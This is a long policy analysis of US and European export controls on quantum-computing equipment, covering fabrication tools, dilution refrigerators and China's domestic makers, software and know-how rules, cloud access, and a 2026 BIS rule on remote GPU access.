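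CNAS explains that advanced tools for 300 mm wafers give cleaner surfaces and more uniform devices, leading to longer-lived qubits and fewer rejects. In 2025 the Belgian research centre imec made both superconducting and spin qubits on 300 mm wafers. However, many developers still prefer 150 to 200 mm wafers, which are cheaper and let engineers try new designs faster. A control on the most advanced tools would therefore make it harder to produce large, consistent batches, but research could continue.

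A government could lower the limits to cover older tools as well, but nearly all the burden would fall on the chip industry. The quantum market is so small that quantum laboratories must buy only a small share of etching machines. If that share were one in a thousand, to take a hypothetical figure, officials would have to license 999 ordinary sales to catch the one to a quantum laboratory. Chinese toolmakers also sell deposition and etching machines for older kinds of chip, so a ban would send them more customers.

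The entry for electron microscopes, 3B903, suggests a more careful method. BIS wanted to control microscopes that can be used to copy chip designs without restricting those that chip factories use for inspection. It therefore exempted microscopes designed to accept the standard boxes in which factories move wafers, because factories need that feature and people copying chips don't.

To do the same for quantum work, officials would need a feature that quantum engineers want and chipmakers don't. An evaporator that tilts the wafer and lets in oxygen between two layers of aluminium is a good candidate, and no quantum entry specifically covers one. But a capable laboratory could adapt an ordinary evaporator by adding a tilting stage and a gas valve. Officials could instead control what goes into the tool. The enriched-silicon entries do this by covering the special gas, while the chip rules cover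 the machine that turns it into a crystal layer. This avoids most of the damage to the chip trade, but it works only if the input is hard to get, and enriched silicon isn't hard enough to get.

That leaves controls on named buyers or particular uses. These spare ordinary chip companies, but they are hard to check in a shared cleanroom, where one group may use a machine to etch quantum chips and another may use it to etch optical sensors. Officials can verify a machine's location much more easily than its use.

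Making good qubits takes more than owning the tools. The United States has some of the world's leading chip-tool companies, yet CNAS found no American commercial foundry that offers industrial-scale production of superconducting or spin qubits to all customers. Setting up a line would cost several hundred million dollars or more, and much of the work would be learning to run familiar machines with far fewer defects. If American firms find this difficult even with full access to the tools, a lack of process knowledge may hold back a rival's engineers more than a lack of machines.

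## Cryogenics and the record of controls on ultra-cold refrigerators

Refrigerators are a good test of whether withholding equipment slows a rival down. When governments first considered quantum controls, a few European companies made most of the world's powerful dilution refrigerators, which superconducting quantum computers needed to run. Between 2021 and 2025, China went from having no manufacturers to at least ten, according to PostQuantum's *China's Quantum Supply Chain*. Experts disagree about how much the controls contributed to this.

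### How to reach a hundredth of a degree

A modern dilution refrigerator contains two machines. The first, a pulse-tube cooler, goes from room temperature to about 4 kelvin:

1. A compressor and a valve push helium gas into a tube at high pressure and let it out again, once or twice a second.
2. On the way in, the gas passes through a porous block that absorbs its heat.
3. The rising pressure warms the gas already in the tube, and this heat escapes at the tube's warm end.
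4. When the pressure falls, the gas expands and gets colder. It flows back past the cold end and takes heat from whatever engineers have attached there.

Most models do this in two stages, one at around 45 kelvin and the other at 3 or 4. Only gas moves in the cold part, which keeps vibration fairly low. The cooler can't get much colder because helium turns into a liquid near the temperature of the second stage.

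The second machine, the dilution unit, uses the mixture of helium-3 and helium-4:

1. The refrigerator liquefies the mixture and cools it below about 0.87 kelvin, where it separates into two layers. Nearly pure helium-3 floats on helium-4 that has some helium-3 dissolved in it.
2. Pumps draw vapour from a warmer chamber connected to the lower layer. The vapour is almost all helium-3, which evaporates more easily.
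3. Helium-3 from the upper layer dissolves into the lower one to replace what the pumps removed. This absorbs heat, much as evaporation does, and cools the plate that holds the quantum chip.
4. The pumps send the helium-3 gas back to the top of the refrigerator, which cools and liquefies it again.

The process works even near absolute zero because helium-4 can still hold 6 to 7 per cent helium-3. In practice, stray heat and imperfect heat exchangers keep most machines from cooling below about 10 millikelvin (10 thousandths of a kelvin).

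A refrigerator's lowest temperature is a poor guide to how big a quantum computer it can support, because cables, amplifiers and control signals all bring in heat. Engineers also need to know its cooling power, the amount of heat it can remove per second at a given temperature. For an ideal dilution unit, this is about 84 × n × T² watts, where n is the flow of helium-3 in moles per second and T is the temperature in kelvin. Removing 600 microwatts (millionths of a watt) at 0.1 kelvin takes about 0.0007 moles per second, or roughly a litre of room-temperature gas per minute. At 20 millikelvin, the same flow removes only 24 microwatts.

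### Which machines need this much cooling

Superconducting processors typically run at 20 millikelvin or below, according to BIS, to keep stray heat from flipping the qubits. Silicon-spin machines usually run at similar temperatures, but in 2020 groups in Sydney and Delft ran silicon-spin qubits above 1 kelvin, where simpler refrigerators can remove far more heat. If developers can make such qubits accurate enough in large numbers, a silicon-spin computer could run without a dilution refrigerator.

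Ion and neutral-atom machines already run without ultra-cold refrigerators. Some builders cool their ion traps to a few kelvin, partly to improve the vacuum, and they may care more about vibration than about reaching a lower temperature. *Low Vibration Closed-Cycle Flow Cryostat for Ion-Cavity Experiments* (2026), for example, describes a cooled trap for experiments that link ions to single photons. A limit on cooling power at 0.1 kelvin doesn't affect this equipment, though a limit on pulse-tube coolers might.

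### The limits on coolers and cold electronics

Entry 3A904 on the American list has two parts. The first covers systems "rated to provide" at least 600 microwatts of cooling power at or below 0.1 kelvin for more than 48 hours. The 48-hour condition excludes many small magnetic refrigerators, which hold their lowest temperature for a limited time before they need resetting. The second part covers two-stage pulse-tube coolers that can stay below 4 kelvin and provide at least 1.5 watts at or below 4.2 kelvin.

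BIS based the limit for complete systems on what was commercially available. It reasoned that basic researchers tend to use the least powerful systems and developers of large quantum computers the most powerful ones, but it admitted that the distinction "is not clear-cut". So the agency set the limit in the middle of the range on the market, without working out how much cooling a dangerous computer would need.

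The pulse-tube limit matches a common commercial rating. Cryomech, an American manufacturer that Bluefors now owns, sells one popular model rated at 1.5 watts and a smaller one rated at 1 watt. Only the larger one needs a licence under this entry, but a buyer might get 2 watts from two of the smaller ones. American rules also normally treat an assembled machine as one item, so a refrigerator below 600 microwatts can usually be exported without a licence even if it contains a listed cooler that would need one on its own.

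Entry 3A901 covers electronics that work inside the refrigerator. Part of it covers CMOS chips (the standard type) designed to operate at 4.5 kelvin or below, regardless of performance. That could affect chips for cooled telescopes and particle detectors, although BIS added notes that give a chip designed for other equipment the same classification as that equipment.

The other part covers parametric amplifiers, which boost the faint signals from the qubits. It applies to amplifiers designed for use below 1 kelvin and at some frequency between 2 and 15 gigahertz, with a noise figure below 0.015 decibels. With the usual reference temperature of 290 kelvin, this corresponds to about 1 kelvin of added noise. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum of about 0.12 kelvin for a standard amplifier at 5 gigahertz, so the limit covers only devices reasonably close to the best possible. This limit is a better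 measure of usefulness for quantum computing than the one on refrigerators, because few other users need an amplifier this quiet.

### What the refrigerator limit catches

The table below scales cooling power to 0.1 kelvin using the T² rule, so that machines rated at different temperatures can be compared. PostQuantum gives the figures for the Proteox and the XLD1000sl. The other figures come from sources from the laboratories that own the machines, including the University of Notre Dame's *BlueFors LD400 Dilution Refrigerator Systems* and Peking University's *Equipments*.

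| Machine | Stated cooling power | At 0.1 K, in microwatts | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden MNK-126-450, Peking University | 450 µW at 0.12 K | About 310 | No |
| Bluefors LD400, Notre Dame | Over 14 µW at 0.02 K | At least 350 | Probably not |
| Leiden CF-CS81-600, Peking University | 1,059 µW at 0.12 K | About 735 | Depends on its rating |
| Oxford Instruments Proteox | Over 850 µW at 0.1 K | Over 850 | Yes |
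| Bluefors XLD1000sl | Over 1,000 µW at 0.1 K | Over 1,000 | Yes |

The second Leiden machine is hard to classify because the entry goes by a system's rating. Its measured power is above the limit, but if the "600" in its name is a guaranteed 600 microwatts at 0.12 kelvin, the rating works out to about 420 microwatts at 0.1 kelvin, which is below the limit. A maker that quotes its guaranteed minimum could therefore sell a more capable refrigerator without a licence than one that quotes its best result.

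The limit also applies to each system separately. A buyer could put two 450-microwatt refrigerators side by side, each with its own small processor, or try to build both dilution units into one larger machine. The second option takes substantial engineering work, but Chinese researchers have already combined four units in one machine.

### The market before the controls

Bluefors in Finland, Oxford Instruments in the United Kingdom and Leiden Cryogenics in the Netherlands together held about 70 per cent of the world market, according to PostQuantum. Asia Times also counted the American company Lake Shore Cryotronics among the main suppliers. PostQuantum puts the whole market at only $200 million to $320 million in 2025.

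American developers depended on the same few companies. IBM's Quantum System Two uses a Bluefors platform designed for more than 1,000 qubits. According to War on the Rocks, a disruption to the supply of dilution refrigerators would halt American work on superconducting quantum computers within months. If a buyer with IBM's resources would struggle to replace its refrigerators, it was reasonable to expect a Chinese laboratory to struggle too.

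European controls on cryogenic refrigerators mattered more than the later American rule, because American rules generally apply to a European refrigerator bound for China only if American parts make up more than a quarter of its value. Some European controls already covered these refrigerators when Lawfare discussed the controls in August 2024. But the European controls had gaps, and a Beijing institute reportedly got Bluefors machines after Britain refused to let Oxford Instruments supply it.

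### What Chinese companies built

Chinese manufacturers began delivering refrigerators in 2023. Except where the text names another source, PostQuantum supplies the dates and figures in this table:

| Maker and machine | Date | Power at about 0.1 K, in microwatts | Other details |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuantumCTek, ez-Q Fridge | First deliveries in mid-2023; "mass production" announced in February 2024 | 450 | About 10 mK; cools down in under 40 hours |
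| Origin Quantum, SL1000 | Off the production line in June 2024 | 1,000 | Room for 840 coaxial cables |
| Hefei Zhileng, ZL-DR400 | Delivered in June 2024 | About 400, judging by its name | 7.45 mK; company claims capacity for 60 machines a year |
| CETC, XS1000 | Unveiled in November 2025 | About 1,000, judging by its name | Made by a state-owned electronics group |
| CASQI, research system | Paper published in December 2025 | 2,000 | 6.6 mK; two pulse-tube coolers and four dilution units |

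Chinese state media confirm some of the dates. CGTN's *China makes breakthrough in quantum computing dilution refrigerator* (2024) reports the SL1000's production, and China Daily's *GUi-backed company sets new record with dilution refrigerator* (2024) gives the delivery date and temperature of Zhileng's machine. Neither is independent evidence of performance, and the China Daily item promotes a company on behalf of one of its backers. The Quantum Insider advised readers to wait for independent confirmation of such announcements, and noted that Chinese news services had already reported domestic production by Origin Quantum in October 2023.

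The records are less impressive than they sound. A Leiden refrigerator that Peking University has used since 2012 gets below 6 millikelvin, colder than Zhileng's "record-breaking" 7.45. The SL1000 matters more because its stated cooling power is comparable to that of a large Bluefors machine. CASQI, a company spun out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, achieved higher cooling power, but by combining several units in a way that might be hard to manufacture and maintain.

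It's also unclear how many machines these companies sell. Liangyi Technology, the independent Chinese maker with the highest revenue, took in 74.35 million yuan (about $10 million) in 2024, up 177 per cent in a year. That is 3 to 5 per cent of PostQuantum's estimate of the world market in 2025. Zhileng's capacity of 60 machines a year would be a large share of such a small market, but it may not sell that many.

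PostQuantum also reports that no Chinese maker has published vibration data, and that Chinese machines have run for two or three years at most, whereas Western ones have records going back a decade or more. It adds that many of the quoted temperatures are for an empty refrigerator, without hundreds of cables and a working processor. A laboratory about to install an expensive chip would want the missing data, though its absence doesn't prove that the machines are poor.

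Reliability matters much more as computers grow. Suppose a code-breaking machine needs 100 refrigerators working at once, and each fails at random about once a year. One will fail every 3.7 days on average, so a calculation lasting 2.66 days would have about a 48 per cent chance of finishing without a failure. If each refrigerator failed only once in five years, the chance would be about 86 per cent. A Chinese refrigerator that is good enough for an experiment today might therefore still limit a very large machine.

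### The foreign parts that remain

Pulse-tube coolers may be the most important part that Chinese makers of dilution refrigerators still import. PostQuantum names Cryomech and Japan's Sumitomo as the dominant suppliers, and says that the Chinese company Lihan doesn't make coolers good enough for these refrigerators. If that is right, a control on pulse-tube coolers could slow all ten Chinese manufacturers.

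There is some reason to doubt the strength of this chokepoint. BIS has applied a presumption of denial to exports of powerful pulse-tube coolers to China since September 2024, yet Zhileng's technicians were assembling refrigerators in April 2025, and CASQI reported a machine with two pulse-tube coolers that December. These companies may have used stockpiled coolers, smaller ones below the limit, or coolers made in Japan or China. A stockpile would run out, but the other sources could last. Officials would learn more about the chokepoint by identifying the source than by counting refrigerator makers again.

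CSSC Pengli, part of the state shipbuilding group, could help close the gap. It makes about 1,000 Gifford-McMahon coolers a year, mainly for hospital scanners. These reach temperatures similar to those of pulse tubes but vibrate more because they have a moving part in the cold section. Entry 3A904 doesn't cover them. Engineers might use them in dilution refrigerators despite the vibration, or the company might apply its experience to pulse tubes.

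Parametric amplifiers are another gap in China's commercial supply. PostQuantum found no Chinese company selling the most useful type, although researchers at the University of Science and Technology of China have made parametric amplifiers for their own use. An amplifier of this type is a superconducting chip with many Josephson junctions, so a team that can make good qubits already has most of the skills needed to make one. Export controls on amplifiers probably add some delay but seem unlikely to stop a leading laboratory.

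The makers also need helium-3, though PostQuantum seems to overstate the shortage. It puts world output at under 200 litres a year, a small fraction of the CNAS estimate. At PostQuantum's figure of 25 to 100 litres per refrigerator, that would fill only two to eight machines a year worldwide.

### Did the controls create the industry?

RUSI's commentary explains how controls can help a local supplier. Chinese laboratories used to have little reason to risk an important experiment on an unproven local refrigerator when they could buy a well-known European one. Controls took away that choice for many of them, so they had to buy locally and help their suppliers improve. The local companies also had an advantage in repairs, because a foreign machine might have to go back to Europe or the United States. Export paperwork added to the foreign firms' disadvantage.

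Pengli's founder, Chen Jie, gave a similar account. In a June 2023 interview that PostQuantum quotes, Chen called the Entity List the "Honor Roll" and described a flood of orders from customers who could no longer buy American cryogenic equipment. Another company, Scikro, distributed Bluefors systems in China until restrictions cut off its supply, then turned to domestic alternatives. These cases show that controls moved some demand, though Chen had a commercial interest in describing strong sales.

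China was already making ultra-cold refrigerators before the export controls of 2024, so those controls can't have created the industry. QuantumCTek was delivering refrigerators more than a year before the American rule of September 2024, and Origin Quantum produced its 1,000-microwatt machine that June. France and Britain had introduced controls in February and April, but that left too little time to develop a refrigerator by June. If controls did create the industry, they must have been earlier restrictions on named buyers, such as the Entity List additions of November 2021, or restrictions that companies expected to follow.

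Other evidence suggests that China would have built refrigerators even without export controls. Pengli's parent group approved its quantum refrigeration project in 2018. Zhileng's founders wanted to end imports, and Asia Times reports that they were to receive seed money from a state-owned investment group in Hefei. But BIS began reviewing emerging technologies, including quantum, in 2018, so even Pengli's project may have been partly a response to US policy.

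PostQuantum makes a similar claim about the high-density microwave connectors that carry signals into the refrigerator. Origin Quantum announced a Chinese version days after the Entity List additions of May 2024, and PostQuantum treats this as retaliatory innovation. The company may have timed the announcement as a reply, but it must have started the work earlier, because such a part takes more than a few days to develop.

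Lasers are a useful comparison because the 2024 rule added no entry for them. The Chinese company Precilaser has still become a serious competitor, and according to RUSI it has sold nearly a hundred sets to Harvard University. PostQuantum reports that some Chinese lasers cost a third as much as foreign ones. So Chinese firms can replace imported quantum equipment without a new control to push them. The comparison is imperfect because China already had a large laser industry and some lasers were on older control lists.

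Even if China was always going to build its own refrigerators, the controls may have slowed it down, as the IISS analysis reported by The Quantum Insider suggests. A laboratory that would have bought a proven Bluefors machine might have waited for a domestic one, or spent months fixing it. But domestic production gives every laboratory in China a supplier that foreign governments can't cut off.

### A comparison that could settle the dispute

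The best test would use purchases on both sides of the 600-microwatt limit. Chinese universities often publish the results of large equipment tenders, including the winning brand. Researchers could sort purchases by cooling power and compare the share of domestic machines before and after the controls. They would have to leave out buyers on the Entity List, who face restrictions at every power level. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

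| Refrigerators bought by unlisted laboratories | Domestic share before | Domestic share after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the limit | 10% | 70% | +60 points |
| Below the limit | 10% | 40% | +30 points |

Subsidies, patriotism and better Chinese products would affect both rows. If they affected both equally, they would explain 30 points of the rise in the above-limit row, and the controls would explain the other 30. If both rows rose by the same amount, the controls on refrigerators probably had little effect of their own.

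This comparison would still understate how much controls encouraged substitution. A laboratory that can legally import a small refrigerator may buy a Chinese one because it fears a lower limit or being added to the Entity List. Chinese makers might also have started with smaller machines because they are easier to build, which would also hide the effect. Researchers could reduce these problems by comparing purchases before and after each European government acted, and by doing the same for lasers.

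Researchers can't tell from purchase records whether the controls delayed quantum computing. They would need to know how long laboratories waited for a refrigerator, how much of the time it worked, and how many qubits it could support under full load. If Chinese machines now match imported ones on those measures, the controls have little value left. The controls may still be delaying progress if laboratories get far less work out of the Chinese machines, even though China has plenty of factories.

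### Can officials recognise a military refrigerator?

Kop's claim that the military uses of "specialized cryogenics" stand out depends mostly on the word "specialized". Cryogenics in general includes liquid oxygen for hospitals, at 90 kelvin, and liquid nitrogen for preserving biological samples, at 77 kelvin. Dilution refrigerators are much rarer, but most of their users are civilian scientists, many of whom don't work on quantum computing.

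Notre Dame has two Bluefors LD400 refrigerators for measuring the electrical, magnetic and optical behaviour of materials. It has dedicated one of them to experiments on qubits made from electrons on solid neon. An inspector at the university couldn't tell from the model which refrigerator holds the qubits, so a customs officer has little chance of telling at the border which ones will.

A refrigerator with high cooling power isn't necessarily meant for a quantum computer. A low-temperature physics facility of the Chinese Academy of Sciences uses a commercial refrigerator with 900 microwatts of cooling power at 0.1 kelvin, 50% above the American limit. Scientists use it to screen samples quickly in a strong magnetic field before studying them at lower temperatures. An export officer who looked only at its cooling power would think it was meant for a large quantum processor.

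Kop's drafting advice is more useful here than the classification. Kop recommends limits on measurable cryogenic performance and warns against bans on whole product families, which would also cover research equipment and spare parts. Kop also suggests reliability measures for cryogenic systems. Reliability may be what Chinese makers most lack, but an exporter can't easily certify how often a new refrigerator will break down over ten years.

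Physical layout might separate the uses better than cooling power does. The academy's refrigerator has a sample space 39.4 millimetres across, inside a magnet, which is enough for a small crystal but not for a large processor with hundreds of cables. The SL1000 has room for 840 cables. Officials could exempt refrigerators with a small sample space and few signal lines, just as BIS exempts microscopes with a feature that chip factories need. A buyer could try to remove the magnet and rebuild the inside, so the exemption would need to prohibit major changes and perhaps include a right to inspect.

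Officials could also raise the limit. If the SL1000 performs as advertised, Chinese quantum developers can buy a comparable refrigerator at home, and a licence requirement at 600 microwatts mostly reduces European companies' sales and keeps better equipment from Chinese physicists. A limit well above 1,000 microwatts would mainly cover platforms built to cool many more qubits, which Chinese firms have yet to manufacture in quantity. Before raising the limit, governments would need an independent test of the SL1000 under full load.

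Future quantum computers may need a different kind of refrigerator. CNAS lists wiring, vibration and heat management as growing obstacles for today's refrigerators, and recommends research on new designs that use less helium-3. Even a perfectly enforced limit on current refrigerators might then fail to cover the ones that future computers need.

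## Software, know-how and cloud access

Customs officers can stop a quantum computer's refrigerator at a port, but software and know-how can leave the country by email, and customers abroad can use a quantum computer over the cloud without moving it. *Digitizing Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the American system to 1949, when most controlled exports were physical goods that officials could inspect before they left. As exports became less tangible, the government made companies more responsible for knowing their customers and monitoring how they use what they buy.

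The upper layers of the quantum stack are also hard to classify, because the same knowledge can take several legal forms. Debates about them often mix up four things:

| | Example | American treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Published tools | A free toolkit for writing quantum programs | Outside the regulations |
| Proprietary control and error-correction software | A company's own program for tuning qubits | On a quantum entry only if it helps to make certain listed parts |
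| Calibration data and fabrication recipes | Pulse settings for a chip; oxygen pressure for a Josephson junction | Depends mainly on whether the information is for making a device or running it |
| Remote use | An hour on a processor in another country | Generally not an export |

### Published tools

Many people who program quantum computers use free toolkits such as IBM's Qiskit. The American export regulations generally don't apply to software or know-how that its owner has published, which means making it available to the public and letting anyone pass it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. Because this exclusion covers the regulations as a whole, including the Entity List, even a listed university can download a published toolkit without a licence.

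The exclusion depends on whether the owner has published the material, however useful it is. For example, BIS wants to control software for designing advanced qubit chips, but anyone may have Qiskit Metal, a tool for laying out superconducting ones, because IBM has published it. A competitor's unpublished program with the same functions might need a licence. The exclusion doesn't cover unpublished improvements to a published tool, and publishing a chip's design doesn't exempt the chip itself from controls.

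Doing this differently would be hard, because a government can't recall a file that thousands of people have copied, and an American appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Secrecy may not last long anyway, as Google and its partners found when they withheld their elliptic-curve circuits.

### Proprietary software

Four entries in the 2024 rule cover unpublished software and know-how for quantum items. All of them focus on making things:

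| Entry | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 4D906 | Software for developing or producing qubit chips and control devices for a listed computer | Software for running the computer |
| 4E906 | Know-how for developing or producing those parts or the 4D906 software, and for using that software | Know-how for running the computer |
| 3D901 | Software for developing or producing very quiet amplifiers and cryogenic wafer probers | Software for refrigerators and cold CMOS chips |
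| 3E901 | Know-how for developing or producing the listed cold electronics, refrigerators, probers and purified materials | Know-how for operating them |

BIS could easily have gone further and controlled know-how for using quantum computers. An older entry, 4E001, covers know-how for both making and using ordinary listed computers, but BIS excluded quantum computers from it. The agency's explanation of 3D901 mentions software for "operation, or maintenance", although the entry covers only development and production. Exporters have to follow the entry, so the extra wording mostly adds confusion.

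Error-correction software shows how much the legal form matters. A surface-code logical qubit of distance 21 uses 440 of its 881 physical qubits to check for errors. A superconducting machine might read those 440 qubits a million times a second, producing 440 million results per second for each logical qubit. A program called a decoder has to work out which errors have occurred from these results as fast as they arrive.

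A company needs no licence to publish its decoder. It probably doesn't need one under 4D906 to sell the decoder as a program for running a computer either, because the program doesn't help anyone develop or produce a part. But if it builds the same method into a control unit specially designed for a listed computer, the unit is hardware under 4A906.c and needs a licence.

The reasoning behind stack-aware control supports BIS's decision to leave the software that runs the machine mostly uncontrolled. The drawback is that a buyer can import a computer and then improve it with better software. But decoding is an active research field with many published methods, so a rival with good programmers could probably replace a withheld decoder fairly quickly.

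### Calibration data and recipes

Calibration data are the settings that make a particular chip work, such as each qubit's frequency and the strength and length of the pulses that drive it. The settings drift, so operators keep remeasuring them. A file for one chip is of little direct use on another, but a competitor could use files from many chips to judge how consistent the maker's manufacturing process is.

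A fabrication recipe is more valuable because it can work in another laboratory. In a common type of superconducting qubit, the frequency varies roughly with the square root of the current that the Josephson junction can carry. If that current is 2 per cent too high, a 5-gigahertz qubit ends up about 50 megahertz off target, which can be enough to interfere with a neighbouring qubit. The conditions that keep the error small, such as the oxygen pressure and how long the metal is exposed, can take years to find but might fit on one page.

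BIS's entry for an advanced type of transistor, 3E905, explicitly controls "process recipes", which BIS defines as the conditions and parameters for a particular process step. None of the quantum entries mentions recipes or calibration data, although 4A906.c covers hardware for calibrating qubits. Entry 4E906 probably covers a recipe for a listed chip anyway, because a recipe is know-how for production.

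The regulations' General Technology Note also limits these entries to know-how that is "required", meaning peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. Jacobson and Burton's *BIS Issues Advisory Opinion Confirming that the EAR's General Technology Note Applies* reports that BIS confirmed in 2014 that the note applies to every technology entry, even those that don't mention it. So a company's general laboratory manual wouldn't need a licence just because the company also makes a listed chip.

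The rules are less clear when the same recipe works for chips of several sizes. Suppose a company makes a 60-qubit chip with an average error of 0.3 per cent, which is not controlled. The company seems to need no licence to export its junction recipe, even if a buyer could use it to make a 1,100-qubit chip, which is controlled if its error is 0.6 per cent or less. Another company that developed the same recipe for a controlled 1,100-qubit chip would probably need a licence to export it.

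Calibration data raise a similar problem, because American rules treat testing and quality checks as part of production but operation and maintenance as use. Measurements of a listed chip at the factory, taken to decide whether to accept it, may be production know-how. Similar measurements taken a month later to keep the machine running look like operating information, which 4E906 doesn't cover.

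### Why renting a machine is generally not an export

The rule on remote use comes from an advisory opinion about ordinary computers. In October 2008 a company asked how the regulations applied to businesses that sell computing capacity for storing data or running programs. BIS (2009) concluded that the service of providing computing capacity is not subject to the regulations, and BIS (2014) restated that conclusion. Customers of such a service receive the results of a calculation, but the computer stays where it is.

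The provider can still become an exporter if it sends something controlled along with the service, a condition DeButts (2014) stresses in a summary of the opinions. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), a provider generally isn't the exporter of data that customers put on its servers and retrieve. Nixon Peabody's *The Export Control Implications of Cloud Computing* (2011) points out that this leaves the customer responsible. An American engineer who uploads a controlled chip design to a server abroad may therefore need a licence, even though the server's owner doesn't.

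The 2014 opinion applied the same reasoning to software that a customer uses online without downloading it. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* objects that the foreign user gets the same use from the software as if it were on a local hard drive. That criticism is fair if a control is meant to deny a capability, but the distinction between online use and download makes sense if the control is meant to keep a rival from possessing, copying or studying the item. A provider can also end a subscription much more easily than a government can recover an exported machine.

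Quantum companies rely on these opinions. IonQ (2025), an American maker of trapped-ion computers, cites them in its export policy and tells customers that providing cloud services is not a controlled activity. It also classifies two of its machines, Forte Enterprise and Tempo, as EAR99, the category for items subject to the regulations but not on the control list. The classification hardly matters for remote users, because by BIS's reasoning a provider could also rent out access to a computer above the control limits.

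IonQ also points out that sending controlled files across a border with end-to-end encryption isn't an export until the recipient opens them, provided nobody intentionally stores them in an arms-embargoed country. This helps with storage more than with quantum computing, because a provider ordinarily has to read a circuit to run it. A customer whose circuit contains controlled information therefore can't rely on encryption alone.

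### One user, three acts

Suppose a physicist at a Chinese university downloads an American toolkit, rents time on an American quantum computer, and then asks the company for calibration files. The result depends on what the physicist receives and, in one case, on whether the university is on the Entity List:

| Act | University not on the Entity List | University on the Entity List |
|---|---|---|
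| Downloads a published toolkit | No licence | No licence |
| Rents processor time | Generally no licence | Generally no licence for the computing itself |
| Receives error rates that the company has published | No licence | No licence |
| Receives unpublished settings for running a machine | Generally no licence | Licence needed |
| Receives unpublished data needed to produce a listed chip | Licence needed, presumption of denial | Licence needed, presumption of denial |

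The physicist can therefore run experiments on a listed American computer but can't get the know-how for making its chip. If the physicist moved to a laboratory in the United States, a general licence would usually allow the release of that know-how there.

Other rules can still restrict cloud access. Davis Wright Tremaine warn that Treasury sanctions may bar a cloud company from serving users in embargoed countries, so a physicist in Iran would probably be turned away. BIS also has "catch-all" rules for dangerous uses. According to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, the agency warned in 2025 that giving Chinese users access to advanced chips for training AI models could require a licence if it might support military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. That guidance concerned AI, but a quantum provider that knew it was serving a weapons laboratory would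 be unwise to rely on the 2009 opinion.

### The "cloud loophole"

Kop takes the phrase "cloud loophole" from Rand and Rand and reports that they see it as one of the main ways traditional export controls fail. Refusing to ship a machine achieves little if a rival can use it over the internet. Kop describes users who "tunnel" through hardware controls by renting time on a foreign processor. Only ordinary data, such as measurement results, cross the border, but the users still learn from working with scarce equipment.

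Cloud access is a loophole in the controls. The random-circuit experiment on IBM's Nighthawk r2 ran through the company's ordinary cloud service, and no quantum entry on the control lists would have stopped a Chinese group from paying for the same run. How much a rival gains from cloud access is less clear, because renting a quantum computer can provide answers to calculations, practice in programming, or knowledge of how to build one.

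Renting time on a quantum computer through the cloud teaches a user very little about how to build one. The user submits a circuit and gets back a list of zeros and ones, which reveals almost nothing about how the maker grew its oxide barriers or wired its refrigerator. Some services have let users shape the control pulses, which reveals more about how the hardware behaves. Even so, users mainly gain skill in programming and in testing methods for reducing errors. Kop is right that users keep what they learn, but they could also get most of it from published papers or a Chinese machine.

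The answers themselves probably have little military value so far, because Krelina found little practical advantage in mid-2025. The objection will get weaker as machines improve, so it supports monitoring remote access without restricting it for now, more than leaving it unrestricted permanently.

Rented quantum computers are especially poorly suited to code-breaking. To break an RSA key on one, a foreign intelligence service would ordinarily have to give the provider the key. An American company, and potentially the American government, could then see whose messages the service was trying to read. A weapons laboratory simulating a new alloy would have less to hide, since civilian chemists run similar calculations. The cloud loophole may therefore matter more for simulation than for code-breaking, the threat governments mention most.

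Remote access can also help the host country, because providers can see which institutions use their machines, how large their circuits are and how quickly they improve. This information is useful because Western researchers regard China's quantum sector as opaque. If the host shuts Chinese users out, it loses this information and gives them another reason to depend on Chinese quantum clouds. But sensible users won't run secret work on a foreign machine, so the data would mostly reveal the state of open research.

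### Identity checks, logs and limits on workloads

Kop proposes that governments require providers to check who their customers are, limit access by purpose, keep records that auditors can inspect, and confine sensitive work to allied countries where courts could enforce the rules. The proposal doesn't include a ban on foreign users. For the most sensitive research, Kop points to the American Science and Security Platform, a closed government computing system, as a way to let vetted allies work under monitoring without exporting hardware.

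Identity checks are probably the easiest control on cloud access to evade, though they are also the easiest to require. Cadence's Chinese customer was an alias of a listed military university, and a cloud user can use a borrowed account much more easily than a company can hide a shipment. Some quantum companies also sell time on their machines through larger cloud firms, so they may know less about the user than the reseller does.

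Logging has a precedent in physical goods. According to CSIS, some American licences for machine tools required the buyer to print out details of what the machine was doing and send them to BIS. Cloud companies would find this much easier, since they need records of jobs for billing anyway. Interpreting the records would be harder than collecting them. A former official asked CSIS, "how do I know what all these 1s and 0s mean?" Most people CSIS interviewed wanted the manufacturer to analyse the data and report anything suspicious to the government.

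Limits on workloads look more promising, because a code-breaking calculation would be enormous by today's standards. A government could require extra checks for any job with, say, more than 500 logical qubits and a million Toffoli gates, well below what the published attacks on elliptic-curve encryption need. Providers can count these automatically before a job runs, and officials could change the limit without requiring machines to be redesigned.

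A size limit can't be used to separate code-breaking from chemistry, since useful simulations may need machines of similar size. Providers would have to inspect the circuit to distinguish them, but cryptographers have designed "blind" protocols that let a customer hide a quantum calculation from the computer's owner. The simplest of these protocols need a quantum link between customer and provider. Blind protocols still reveal an upper limit on the calculation's size, so a rule based on size would be harder to evade than one based on purpose.

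Kop's main worry is that large cloud companies might become gatekeepers and use the cost of compliance to keep out start-ups. Kop proposes antitrust enforcement, which tends to be slow. Exempting small jobs would help sooner, because a company with a 50-qubit machine would not have to comply until its hardware was capable enough to be worth regulating.

### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS has now regulated remote access to one kind of computing, through an interim final rule on advanced chips that took effect on 19 November 2026. Section 744.24, which the rule added to the regulations, requires a licence to send covered chips to a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

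Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the details:

- The rule covers items in entries 3A090 and 4A090, except high-bandwidth memory, along with certain related products, software and technology.
- The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it.
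- Data centres that share work as one system count together.
- A centre that starts serving such customers after it has received the chips also needs a licence.

Data centres that were already providing this much computing have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. BIS reviews applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial for quantum exports to China. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because they don't pose the same threat. BIS accepts, as Kop does in proposing workload limits, that the same chips can be harmless or dangerous depending on the job.

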